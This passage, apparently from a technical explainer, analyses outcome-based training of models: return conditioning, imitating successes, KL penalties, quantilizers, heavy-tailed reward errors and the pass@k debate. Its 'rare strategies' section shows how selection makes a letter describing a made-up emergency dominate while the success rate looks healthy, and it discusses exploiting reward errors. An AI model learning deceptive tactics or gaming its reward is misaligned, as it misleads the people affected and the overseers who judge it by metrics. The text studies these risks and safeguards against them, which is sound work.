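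Researchers call this combining of partial runs "stitching". In an easy test, a simple network that used only the current situation did almost as well as methods that estimate values. A decision transformer failed completely, because it also used the history, and no recorded run with that history had reached the goal. In a harder test with distracting extra runs, both the simple network and the decision transformer failed. *Dichotomy of Control*, which deals with luck, does not solve stitching either.

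### One text and a long task

How much these problems matter depends on when chance events happen. A model writes a fund-raising letter word by word, and nothing outside the model intervenes until the letter is finished. Luck affects the outcome only when a reader decides whether to give. If success means receiving a gift, luck weakens the association between better letters and success but doesn't reverse it.

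Suppose one letter persuades 2% of readers to give and another persuades 1%. Starting from an even split, one round of success conditioning raises the better letter's share to 67%. Now suppose that a further 10% of readers would give whichever letter they received. The success rates become 12% and 11%, and the better letter's share rises only to 52%. The model still shifts toward the better letter, but most of the successes it imitates would have happened with either one.

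Conditioning on an extreme return is riskier. In another example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the recorded players chose a safe action half the time and a gamble the other half. The safe action gives a reward slightly below 1, while the gamble rarely gives 1 and otherwise gives nothing. If the safe action gives 0.99 and the gamble succeeds 1% of the time, a model asked for a return of 1 always gambles and gets 0.01 on average. If asked for 0.99, it would choose the safe action.

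A high target can also help, up to a point. Russo simulates a choice among 100 options with returns between 0 and 1. One option reliably returns about 0.9. The other 99 are volatile and average 0.5, with most of their results near 0 or 1. If success means a return above 0.8, the reliable option succeeds 92% of the time and a typical volatile one about 30%, so imitating successes quickly favours the reliable option. If success means a return above 0.99, the reliable option succeeds only 1.5% of the time and a typical volatile one 6.4%. Imitating these successes makes the average return worse than choosing at random. Similarly, a charity that trained its model only on letters that brought in record-breaking gifts might teach it to write letters that usually bring in nothing.

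In a long task, such as negotiating with a supplier or repairing a computer system, chance events also happen between the model's actions. Russo's guarantee still holds if success is a yes or no and the model chooses each action after seeing what has actually happened. But a model that writes a whole plan in advance, including the replies it expects, would take those replies from successful runs, so its plan would suit a supplier who agrees more readily than real suppliers do.

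Successful runs also contain few examples of recovery from bad luck. Russo shows that a situation's frequency in successful runs is its ordinary frequency multiplied by

(success rate from that situation) / (overall success rate).

If half of all repair runs succeed, but only 5% of those with a server crash do, then crashes appear in the successful runs at a tenth of their real frequency. A model trained only on the successful runs has few examples of how to recover from a crash, although crashes will occur at the full rate when it is used. This mismatch does not arise when a model writes a text, because no outside events intervene.

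### When return conditioning gives the best policy

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that return conditioning finds the best policy, given unlimited data, under these conditions:

- Each action has a fixed result, although the starting situation may vary at random.
- From every starting situation, some recorded runs earned the desired return.
- The desired return equals the best return that any policy could achieve from that start.
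- The user lowers the target by each reward as it arrives.

They also give a bound for environments that are only nearly deterministic. Let H be the number of steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each, and let ε be the largest chance that any step has an unexpected result. Let α be the smallest share of recorded runs, from any start, that earned the target. Then the average return falls short of the target by at most

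ε × (1/α + 2) × H².

Rare targets make the bound much weaker. In a ten-step task with ε = 0.001 and α = 0.01, the bound is 10.2, which exceeds the highest possible return of 10 and so guarantees nothing.

Sometimes no target return makes the model reliably choose the best action. Suppose there are two actions. The first succeeds 99% of the time, but the recorded players chose it only 1% of the time. The second succeeds 1% of the time, and they chose it the other 99%. Both account for equally many successes, so a model conditioned on success chooses each half the time. It succeeds 50% of the time, compared with about 2% for the players and 99% for always choosing the first action. The only possible returns are 0 and 1, so the user cannot ask for a return higher than 1.

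Long tasks make good examples scarce even without chance events. In a deterministic game described by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the better opening leads to a higher return only if the player then keeps making a move that the recorded players chose 10% of the time. In a game of H steps, returns high enough to show that the opening is better appear in at most one game in 10^(H/2), or one in ten billion when H is 20. A method that estimates values needs only examples of the individual moves, which are common.

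Their experiments showed the same pattern. In one task, a moving point gained a reward of 1 for each step inside a goal and lost 1 for each step in a ring around it. The recorded random walks usually spent longer in the ring than in the goal, so positive returns were rare and the return-conditioned systems never learned to achieve one. They did well when the reward rose gradually towards the goal. On most of the standard benchmarks, methods that estimate values performed better than return conditioning. Return conditioning did well on a small set of human demonstrations of a pen-handling task, in which the recorded behaviour was already good.

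## What training on a model's own successes computes

Most of the decision transformers described so far learned from other players' games. Outcome-based training instead uses the model's own outputs, after someone has tried them in the world. Every such training rule has a target distribution, which the model would reach with unlimited data and perfect training. The common rules have different targets, although they start from the same success rates.

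### The model's own record

Let y be an output, S the event that it succeeds, and z a hidden fact such as the charity's fame. Any record of trials, whoever made them, shows the success rate

P(S | y) = Σ P(S | y, z) × P(z) × P(y | z) / P(y), summed over the values of z.

The final ratio is how often y occurs at a given value of z divided by how often it occurs overall. Half of the charities' letters were short. Well-known charities sent short letters 90% of the time, a ratio of 1.8, and unknown charities sent them 10% of the time, a ratio of 0.2. The recorded success rate of short letters is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55.

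A model without access to z writes short letters equally often at every value of z, so for its own outputs the ratio is always 1. The expression for P(S | y) then reduces to the back-door adjustment formula, so it equals P(S | do(y)), which is 0.35 for short letters. Douglas and colleagues use a similar formula in their proof that retraining corrects a model's forecasts of its own results.

### Imitating successes

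When a model imitates its own successes, its target is each output's share of those successes. By Bayes' rule, this is

target(y) = base(y) × P(S | do(y)) / Z.

Z makes the probabilities sum to one and is also the model's overall success rate before training. In the letters example, Z is 0.4, which gives long letters the 56% share found earlier.

The formula also holds for a text that the model writes one token at a time. No outside randomness comes in between tokens, so, as Russo notes, imitating each next token of the successful texts gives the right distribution over whole texts.

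### Reward with a KL penalty

A KL penalty leads to a different target. Let r(y) be the average reward of output y, and let q be any distribution that training might produce. Training maximises

J(q) = Σ q(y) × r(y) − β × Σ q(y) × log(q(y) / base(y)).

To find the best q, define a new distribution

p(y) = base(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z again makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β × log(p(y)/base(y)) + β × log Z. When this replaces r(y) in the first formula, the base distribution cancels out and leaves

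J(q) = β × log Z − β × KL(q, p).

The first term is the same for every q, so J is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens when q equals p. Korbak and colleagues interpret p as the result of Bayesian updating, with the base distribution as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence from the reward.

If a gift counts as a reward of 1, a letter's average reward is its success rate. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a long letter by exp((0.45 − 0.35)/0.1), or about 2.72, which produces the 73% share given earlier.

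Without a penalty, J is just the average reward, so the target is the success maximiser.

One round of imitation changes the odds between two outputs by the ratio of their success rates, while a KL-penalised reward changes them according to the difference. Suppose one letter succeeds 1% of the time and another 2%. One round of imitation doubles the odds of the better letter relative to the other, as it would if the rates were 40% and 80%. With β = 0.1, the KL-penalised target multiplies those odds by 1.1 in the first case and by 55 in the second.

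The two targets therefore agree for every set of outputs only if exp(r(y)/β) is proportional to the success rate. This means that the reward must be β times the logarithm of the success rate, plus a constant that is the same for all outputs. To compute this reward, a developer has to estimate each output's success rate. Taking the logarithm of each result doesn't work, because a failure is scored as 0 and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity.

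With a logarithmic reward, a KL penalty of weight β also has the same effect as 1/β rounds of imitation. If r(y) = log P(S | do(y)), the KL-penalised target is proportional to base(y) × P(S | do(y))^(1/β). When β is 1/5, a long letter has a share of 78%, the same as after five rounds of imitation.

### Results that depend on chance

Because donors decide partly by chance, the same letter earns 1 from some of them and 0 from others. The KL-penalised target depends on the average of these results, so the averaging comes before the exponential. Someone who instead averaged exp(reward/β) over the donors would give each letter the weight

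1 − P + P × exp(1/β),

where P is its success rate. With β = 0.1, exp(1/β) is about 22,000, so the weights are almost exactly proportional to P and the long letter's share is 56%, not 73%. This reversed order is the exact conditioning that Levine's variational method replaces.

Other tasks have no such randomness. When a program checks the answer to a sum, a right answer passes every time. Dymetman (2026) analysed this case in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. Every success rate is 0 or 1, so imitating successes removes the failing outputs and keeps the passing ones in their original proportions. Dymetman calls the result the filtered model and proves that the KL-penalised target approaches it as β shrinks to zero. For letters, shrinking β leads to the success maximiser instead.

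Further rounds of imitation change nothing once every output passes. Maximizing reward without a KL penalty has no unique solution, because a model that always gives the same right answer scores as well as one that gives a thousand different right answers. Of all the models whose outputs always pass, the filtered model has the smallest KL divergence from the base model, so even a tiny penalty on that divergence favours it over the others.

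The same β can thus have very different effects. The letters have a base success rate of 40%, and β = 0.1 raises it only to 42%. On a checkable task where 40% of the base model's answers pass, β = 0.1 would raise the pass rate to 99.99%, because the difference in reward between a good answer and a bad one is 1 instead of 0.1. Dymetman suggests choosing the pass rate μ first and working out the penalty from it. If the base model passes at rate A, then

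1/β = log(μ / (1 − μ)) + log((1 − A) / A).

Reaching a 90% pass rate requires a β of about 0.23 if the base model passes 10% of the time and about 0.45 if it passes half the time.

Real models may never match the filtered model. Dymetman showed this with texts of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, where a text passes if its first and last tokens match. The trained model predicted each token from only the previous one, so it could not use the first token when predicting the last. It could still produce passing texts by repeating one token. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on the three texts that repeat a single token, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on just one of them. The filtered model would give about 49% to the other six passing texts.

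A model this limited could have come closer to the filtered distribution. Turning the collapsed model's distribution into the filtered one would require moving 67% of the probability, compared with about 37% for the closest model of the same kind that Dymetman found. The reward gave more weight to passing than to variety. Even a model that could represent the filtered distribution exactly collapsed when β was small, because of the path that training took.

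*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) proposes using other measures of divergence to train towards the filtered model. Some penalise the model for missing any part of that target, which preserves variety but leaves more probability on wrong answers. A single setting controls the trade-off between variety and accuracy.

### Fresh samples or a fixed batch

"Imitating successes" can itself lead to more than one target. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, studied algorithms that draw new samples from the current model at every training step. They found that the common algorithms all push up some increasing function of the probability of success:

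- REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992, raises the success probability itself.
- Training on successful samples raises its logarithm.
- GRPO, which developers often use to train models on checkable problems, approximately raises the arcsine of its square root.

For a single prompt, these functions all have the same maximum, so maximizing any of them leads to the highest possible success rate, given enough steps and a flexible enough model. In the letters example, that means sending only long letters. How can training on successes lead there if imitating them stops at 56%?

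In Russo's comparison, the first training step towards a batch of successful samples points in the same direction as a REINFORCE step. If the developer then draws new samples from the improved model, the next step continues towards the success maximiser. If the developer keeps training on the old batch, the model settles at the success-conditioned policy for the model that produced the batch, so in the letters example even a thousand steps on one batch would end at 56%.

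The choice of function matters more when a model trains on many prompts at once. With the logarithm, a small increase in the success probability counts 50 times as much on a prompt with a 1% success rate as on one with a 50% rate. With GRPO it counts about 5 times as much, and with REINFORCE it counts equally on both. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any of these functions to the plain probability.

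### How much one round can improve

The gain from one round of imitation follows directly from the target formula. Each output's new probability is its old one times P/Z, so the new average success rate is the old average of P² divided by Z. The average of a square is the variance plus the square of the average, which gives

new success rate = Z + (variance of P) / Z.

The letters' success rates are each 0.05 away from their average of 0.4, so their variance is 0.0025. The average success rate rises by 0.0025/0.4 = 0.00625, from 0.4 to 0.40625, a relative gain of 1.5625%.

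Russo proved that three quantities are equal for exact success conditioning:

- the relative improvement in the success rate;
- the size of the change in the policy, measured by chi-squared divergence;
- the action-influence, which is the variance of the success rates divided by the square of their average.

The chi-squared divergence is the average of (new probability / old probability − 1)², with each output weighted by its old probability. The long letter's ratio is 0.5625/0.5 = 1.125 and the short letter's is 0.875. Both differ from 1 by 0.125, so the divergence is 0.125² = 0.015625. The action-influence is (0.05/0.4)², which is also 0.015625.

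In Russo's example with success rates of 49.5% and 50.5%, the action-influence is (0.005/0.5)² = 0.0001. One round therefore raises the success rate only from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is the 1% of the gap mentioned earlier.

The equality is part of a larger result about trust regions. A trust-region method looks for the best policy within a fixed distance of the current one, because estimates made from the current policy's data become unreliable for policies further away. Russo showed that success conditioning exactly solves a trust-region problem in which distance is measured by chi-squared divergence and the limit is the action-influence. In the letters example, a policy that sends long letters a share x of the time has a divergence of (2x − 1)² from an even split. The limit of 0.015625 allows x to be at most 0.5625, which is the share that success conditioning produces.

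Developers usually choose the size of a trust region, but here the data determine it, so the model changes only as much as its choices visibly affect success. This makes the method conservative, and it can be very slow when most successes would have happened anyway. In the earlier example of letters that persuade 1% and 2% of readers, one round raises the success rate by 11%, but by only 0.2% if another 10% of readers give regardless of which letter they receive. The chi-squared limit also restricts rare outputs more than a KL limit does.

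In tasks with several steps, the equality holds for each choice alone, and the total improvement is at least the action-influence at the start. In the card game, a random player wins 1/4 of games after opening with a diamond and 1/2 after opening with a heart. The action-influence of the opening is (1/8)² / (3/8)², or 11%. The win rate rises from 3/8 to 2/3, a gain of 78%, because conditioning also improves the later moves.

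Using the theorem, a developer can measure the change in the policy before trying the new model, by comparing the two models' probabilities on successful runs the developer already has. Russo leaves open how well this works in large-scale training.

Imperfect imitation weakens the guarantee. For text, Russo proves that the trained model's success rate differs from the exact policy's by at most √(Δ/2), where Δ is the model's excess prediction error on the successful texts. In the letters example, this bound guarantees an improvement only if Δ is below about 0.00008. A model could do better than the bound, but imitation error could easily erase a gain as small as 0.00625.

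Many outcomes are amounts of money or ratings. Russo converts these to successes and failures without changing the objective, by scaling every result to lie between 0 and 1 and then counting it as a success with that probability. If the largest possible gift is £100, a gift of £30 counts as a success 30% of the time. A letter's success rate is then its average gift divided by £100, and all the results above apply.

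Russo also gives a formula for substitute measures of success, such as the high targets described earlier. The one-step improvement from a substitute, relative to the improvement from the right measure, is

√(influence on the substitute / influence on the real outcome) × correlation,

where the correlation is between the effects of the actions on the two outcomes. For a choice between a pushy letter that brings in more first-month gifts and a gentler one that wins more lasting donors, the correlation is −1. Every round of training on first-month gifts then makes the wanted outcome worse.

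### Repeated rounds

After k rounds of exact imitation with fresh samples, the target for a single output is

base(y) × P(S | do(y))^k, rescaled.

The odds of an inferior output therefore shrink towards zero, and Douglas and colleagues use this to prove that repeated conditioning converges to an optimal policy. Their theorem assumes a task with a fixed starting point, a fixed number of steps, and finitely many situations and actions. It also assumes that success is binary and depends only on the final situation and action, that the starting policy gives every action a nonzero probability in every situation, and that every update is exact.

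The proof works backwards from the last step. The last choice converges by the argument for single outputs. Once the later choices are close to optimal, the success rate of each earlier action approaches the best rate achievable after it, so the same argument applies to the earlier choice. Repeated training therefore overcomes the problem of openings that other players wasted.

Douglas and colleagues also state that equally good actions keep their original proportions in the limit. This is true of single outputs but not always of sequences. Suppose one opening always wins, while another wins only if the player follows it with a diamond. Random play chooses each opening half the time. After one round of conditioning on success, the player chooses the first opening 2/3 of the time and the second 1/3 of the time, and always follows the second with a diamond. Both openings now win every time,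 so further rounds don't change these proportions. The policy is still optimal, so the error doesn't affect the main conclusion.

Other proofs support that conclusion. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues had already proved convergence for an older algorithm in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021). Brun and Sun point out that the algorithm's update is the same as success conditioning. Their own proof also covers rewards that arrive during the task, and it bounds the number of rounds needed.

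For a single choice, the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the required accuracy, but it depends heavily on how close the options are. Getting within 0.001 of the best success rate takes 19 rounds in the letters example, where Brun and Sun's formula gives an upper bound of 28. With success rates of 49.5% and 50.5%, it takes 110 rounds, and the upper bound is 346. For long tasks in which later rewards count for less, the bound can grow much faster. Standard planning methods need far fewer rounds, but they choose a single action in each situation. Success conditioning keeps sampling every action it started with, so the samples continue to show how well each one works.

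The noughts-and-crosses experiment tests the theory on a small scale. In each round, Douglas and colleagues recorded 10,000 games that the model played while conditioned on winning, then trained the model on them. In theory, the retrained model should play as well without conditioning as the conditioned model that produced the games. After one round it did, with an average score of 0.73 when moving first, against 0.71 for the conditioned model. After the second round it fell short, scoring 0.77 against 0.82.

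When conditioned on winning, the retrained model also improved as second player, with its score rising from 0.62 to 0.68 over the two rounds, even though it had moved first in all the new training games. Without conditioning, its score as second player fell from 0.33 to 0.32. The scores count a draw as half a win, while conditioning on a win treats a draw as a loss, so the outcome used in training differed slightly from the one measured.

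### Several goals at once

These guarantees fail for a popular variation in which one model learns to reach many goals. To avoid wasting failed attempts, the developer relabels each one with whatever it achieved. An attempt to reach goal A that ended at B becomes an example of how to reach B.

*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) shows the problem with two actions and two goals. In one version, each action leads to its own goal 60% of the time and to the other goal 40%. Suppose the model already chooses the best action for each goal and makes 500 attempts at each. For each goal, 300 attempts reach it and 200 reach the other goal.

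After relabelling, 300 of the 500 examples of reaching A used the right action and 200 used the wrong one. A model that imitates them chooses the right action 60% of the time, and its success rate falls from 60% to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. More rounds leave it at 52%. If the developer had kept only the attempts that reached their intended goal, all 300 examples for A would have used the right action.

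Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, explain the loss by splitting each round into two steps. The first step pools the attempts, which averages the policies for all the goals. The second conditions on each goal, which shifts the average towards actions that suit it. The second step always improves the policy, but sometimes by less than the first step worsens it. In one of their examples, a round lowered the results by about 13%, and they prove that a policy can get worse with every round.

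Averaging does the most harm when different goals require different actions in the same situation. In a navigation task where the model attempted one goal nine times as often as the other, it never learned a good route to the rarer goal. Eysenbach and colleagues correct for the averaging by dividing the new policy for a goal by the average policy, then multiplying by the old policy for that goal. The median improvement was 3% on standard tests, 149% when they skewed the tests towards certain actions, and 62% when they skewed them towards certain goals.

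The problem also depends on randomness in the environment. In the two-goal example, relabelling would never attach the wrong action to a goal if each action always led to its own goal. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (2025) proves that the results change only gradually as an environment becomes less deterministic, so a little randomness has a limited effect on them.

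This is consistent with the theorem about repeated conditioning, which applies to a single fixed definition of success. Eysenbach and colleagues show that repeated conditioning reaches the optimal policy if the model only ever attempts one goal and the updates are exact. A charity that trains only on gifts has this guarantee. It could lose the guarantee if it also treated a letter that raised no money but won a volunteer as an example of a good recruitment letter.

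### Confounding removed, selection strength still open

Training on a model's own outcomes removes the confounding of the action, provided that nothing missing from the trained model's input influenced the choice of output. Developers can break this condition by accident. Suppose a model's input includes whether each charity is well known, and the model follows the charities' habits, sending short letters to 90% of donors to well-known charities and 10% of donors to unknown ones. The developer keeps the successful letters, deletes the information about fame and trains a second model on the letters alone. Of these successful letters, 69% are short, the same share as among the successes in the charities' own record, so the second model learns the same mistake.

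Time can also be a confounder. If the model wrote long letters more often in December, when people give more anyway, pooling its results over the year would make long letters seem more effective than they are.

With the condition met, every rule in this table relies on the correct success rates of 0.35 and 0.45.

| Training rule | Target, before rescaling | Long letters | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
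| Imitate successes once | base × P | 56% | 0.406 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | base × exp(P/β) | 73% | 0.423 |
| Imitate successes five times | base × P⁵ | 78% | 0.428 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.02 | base × exp(P/β) | 99% | 0.449 |
| No penalty | only the best output | 100% | 0.450 |

Which row to use depends on what the model is for, so the trial results are not enough to choose one. Korbak and colleagues object to treating a language model as a way to find the single best text, but they concede that there is a case for doing so in tasks such as translation or summarising. A charity with one letter to send is in much the same position. With any row above the last, it would receive fewer gifts in exchange for variety it may not need.

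## When rare strategies take over

Short and long letters were both common before training. Outcome training has more surprising results when the model hardly ever produces the most successful output. Suppose that one letter in a thousand describes a made-up emergency, and that these letters bring in a gift 90% of the time. The rest are split equally between short and long letters, which succeed 35% and 45% of the time, as before.

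After one round of imitating successes, the false emergency makes up 0.001 × 0.9 / 0.4005, or about 0.2%, of letters. Someone who read a few dozen letters would probably not see one. But each round doubles its odds relative to the long letter, because its success rate is twice as high, and after nine rounds it is the most common letter.

| | Short | Long | False emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 49.95% | 49.95% | 0.1% |
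| Imitate successes once | 43.7% | 56.1% | 0.2% |
| Five times | 21.1% | 74.1% | 4.8% |
| Nine times | 4.9% | 47.0% | 48.1% |
| Twelve times | 0.5% | 10.8% | 88.7% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 23.8% | 64.6% | 11.6% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 0.8% | 5.8% | 93.5% |

With a reward of 1 per gift and a KL penalty weighted by β, false emergencies become more common than long letters once β falls below about 0.072. Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises their share from 12% to 93%. At β = 0.02, almost every letter is a false emergency, whereas more than 99% were long letters when there were only two kinds.

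The average success rate rises throughout, from 40% before training to 85% after twelve rounds, so a developer who watched only that number would see nothing wrong. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, an essay about systems that keep retraining on their own output, argues that new behaviours may spread slowly enough for people to step in. A developer who read 100 letters after each round, instead of checking only the final model, would have an 84% chance of seeing a false emergency by the third round, when only 1% of letters contain one.

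### Rarity, advantage and selection strength

Let R be the base probability of the common output divided by that of the rare one, which is 499.5 for the long letter and the false emergency. The rare output overtakes the common one when

number of rounds > log R / log(ratio of their success rates)

or, with a KL penalty, when

β < (difference between their success rates) / log R.

For the false emergency these formulas give 6.21/0.69 = 8.96 rounds and 0.45/6.21 = 0.072.

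Rarity has a modest effect because the selection needed grows only with its logarithm. If the false emergency were a thousand times rarer, with a base probability of one in a million, it would need only about twice as much selection (19 rounds or a β of 0.034). Reducing its advantage has a larger effect. At its original base probability, it would need 59 rounds or a β of 0.008 if it succeeded 50% of the time instead of 90%.

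These figures assume unlimited data. In practice, training can reinforce a letter only if the model writes it. An output with probability p appears at least once in n samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If the base probability of a false emergency is one in a thousand, 1,000 samples contain at least one 63% of the time. If it is one in a million, they contain one only 0.1% of the time. Making a strategy a thousand times rarer doubles the number of rounds it needs to take over, but multiplies the number of samples needed to find it by a thousand.

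A strategy that does turn up can still grow slowly. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calculates how reinforcement learning changes each option's logit, the score that a model converts into a probability. The average change is proportional to the option's current probability multiplied by its advantage over the average result. At the start, the false emergency has ten times the long letter's advantage but is about 500 times rarer, so the long letter's logit rises about 50 times as fast.

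Long letters therefore take over first. Once nearly every letter is long, the average result is close to that of a long letter, so being long gives almost no advantage. The false emergency still has a large advantage and can now become more common whenever the model happens to write one. Yao and colleagues call these stages exploitation and exploration, and think they explain why short and long training runs have led researchers to opposite conclusions.

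He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, found a similar bias in a model that wrote mathematical proofs for a program to check. GRPO almost never raised the probability of the rarest correct proofs. The researchers then reduced the reward for correct proofs that the model was already likely to write. With 32 sampled proofs per problem, the model solved 7,707 of 9,600 training problems before training, 7,860 after ordinary GRPO, and 8,065 after training with the new reward, a stronger KL penalty and two passes over each batch.

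### Quantilizers

A developer can limit how much training raises the probability of rare strategies. Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer for this purpose in 2016. It ranks outputs by expected success and samples from the top fraction q of the base distribution, keeping the relative probabilities of outputs within that fraction unchanged.

With q = 0.1, the best tenth contains all the false emergencies, which are 0.1% of the base distribution, and enough long letters to make up the other 9.9%. The quantilizer therefore writes a false emergency 1% of the time and a long letter 99% of the time.

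No output can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. For any cost that is never negative, this gives

average cost under the quantilizer ≤ average cost under the base distribution / q.

Suppose each false emergency costs the charity £1,000 in lost trust and other letters cost nothing. The average cost per letter is £1 for the base model, £10 for the quantilizer, and about £935 for a KL-penalized model with β = 0.05. The quantilizer's bound applies even to costs that nobody has thought of or measured. But it guarantees little if the base distribution is itself costly, and it weakens as q shrinks. With q = 0.001, the quantilizer writes only false emergencies.

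One round of imitating successes has a similar guarantee. Conditioning on an event of probability Z can make an output at most 1/Z times as likely, or about 2.5 times in the letters example. Repeating either method weakens the guarantee, because each round starts from the distribution the last one produced.

*Safety considerations for online generative modeling* favours a repeated version, in which a system conditions on a high percentile of its past rewards and raises the target as it improves. If the model narrowed its output each round to the tenth of its own letters with the highest expected success, the share of letters using the false emergency would go from 0.1% to 1%, then 10%, then 100%. The essay suggests always drawing a fixed part of the training data, such as half, from the original human examples. In this example, that would delay the takeover by only one round. It would help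 much more if the model kept the best half each time, because the false emergency's share would then grow by 0.1 percentage points per round instead of doubling.

A limit on KL divergence protects much less against very rare outputs than the same limit on chi-squared divergence. Russo compared how high each limit lets the probability of a rare action rise from a base value of δ. The maximum is roughly proportional to √δ under a chi-squared limit and to 1/log(1/δ) under a KL limit. With a limit of 0.1, an output with a base probability of 0.1% can reach 1.1% under chi-squared and 3.7% under KL. An output with a base probability of one in a million can reach 0.03% under chi-squared and 1.2% under KL.

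### Reward errors with heavy tails

This tolerance becomes a serious weakness when a few rare outputs receive enormous rewards by mistake. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a measured reward U that is the sum of the true value V and an error X. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it.

The results depend on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, unlike the normal distribution, which is light-tailed.

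Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³. Errors above 1,000 then have a base probability of one in a billion and average 1,500. A policy that produces such errors in 1% of its outputs gains about 15 in average reward, with a KL divergence of 0.15. A policy that produces errors above a million in 0.001% of its outputs also gains about 15, with a divergence of 0.0003. Kwa and colleagues proved that whenever the reward is heavy-tailed under the base distribution, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the true value is light-tailed, such policies can be no more useful than the base model.

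With heavy tails, the KL-penalised target is also undefined, because the sum of its weights exp(U/β) is infinite for every β. No distribution best balances a high U against a low KL divergence, however strong the penalty.

When errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, the outcome is much better. If the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises it without limit. Independence matters, as an example from Kwa and colleagues shows. The error in their example averages zero at every level of true value, but it varies widely for mediocre outputs and is always zero for very good and very bad ones. Selecting for extremely high rewards then picks mediocre outputs with large errors, so the true value ends up no better than average.

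Other selection methods have the same problem. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true value's, a very high measured reward is far more likely to come from a huge error than from high quality. Outputs with extremely high measured rewards then have, on average, the same true value as outputs from the base distribution. A quantilizer with a tiny q would therefore gain almost nothing, although its cost bound would still hold.

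These theorems are about which policies exist, and training may never find those policies. In the example, errors above a million have a base probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so a training run would never sample one by chance. It would have to reach them gradually, through smaller errors.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, which are networks that score text as a human judge might. They scored 30,000 random sequences with each model, and 16,000 texts from a chatbot with the larger one. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails. They then searched for sequences that the larger model scored highly. Using the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would increase KL divergence by 13.35 and the average reward by less than 0.03. They did not search every possible text, and other rewards could behave differently.

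A yes-or-no result, such as whether a gift arrives, cannot be heavy-tailed because it is never above 1. The false emergency wins without any measurement error, since it really brings in the gifts. A charity that counted pounds could have heavy-tailed errors, for instance if someone occasionally typed £20,000 for a £20 gift. Capping the recorded amount would solve this, but it would also make the training ignore genuine large donations.

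### New strategies or old ones

The best-known rare strategy in machine learning is a move in the game of Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Commentators at first thought move 37, which AlphaGo played, was a mistake. AlphaGo had estimated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. AlphaGo won the game and later the match. It had learned from human games and then by playing against itself, but it also searched ahead before each move, so training alone does not explain the choice.

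Researchers disagree about how often reinforcement learning leads language models to discoveries of this kind. Many measure it with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A rise in pass@1 alone suggests that the model has become more reliable on problems it could already solve, an effect researchers call sharpening. A rise in pass@k for large k suggests that it can solve new problems.

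Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 1% of attempts. Its pass@256 on each is 92%. If training raises the success rate on the first problem to 90% and lowers it on the second to 0.01%, average pass@1 rises from 1% to 45% while average pass@256 falls to 51%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They compared models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when allowed a few attempts at each, but the base models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily.

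Yue and colleagues read a base model's solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved. For 24 out of 25 problems, they found at least one solution with valid reasoning, so lucky guesses do not explain the base models' results. Adding a small KL penalty, which should in theory protect rare solutions, left pass@1 about the same and lowered pass@128 considerably. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, raised the whole pass@k curve.

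One reply was that these training runs were too short. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), an NVIDIA report, describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on mathematics, code, science, puzzles and instruction following. The developers kept a small KL penalty but repeatedly replaced its reference model with a recent copy of the model being trained. Each replacement lets the model move further from its starting point, as a new round of imitation does. Pass@1 improved by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

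In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), a team that included NVIDIA researchers, then tested models from this line of work with thousands of attempts per question. One solved 48 questions that its base model never did, but failed on 175 that the base model solved. On a hard graph-colouring task, long training raised the success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) from 12% to 96%, but both the base and trained models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzle tasks, the trained model stayed ahead even at the largest number of attempts.

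These results come from particular training runs in 2025 and do not set a limit on current models. Some 2026 studies still find sharpening. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a small test on a 14-billion-parameter model, pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 when given up to 64 attempts.

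The strongest evidence for discovery comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026). They trained a small model on a made-up language in which fixed rules replace groups of letters with single letters. The model then had to reduce long strings to one letter. On harder problems, applying the rules one at a time took more steps than would fit in its answer. They rewarded the model only for ending on the right letter in the right format.

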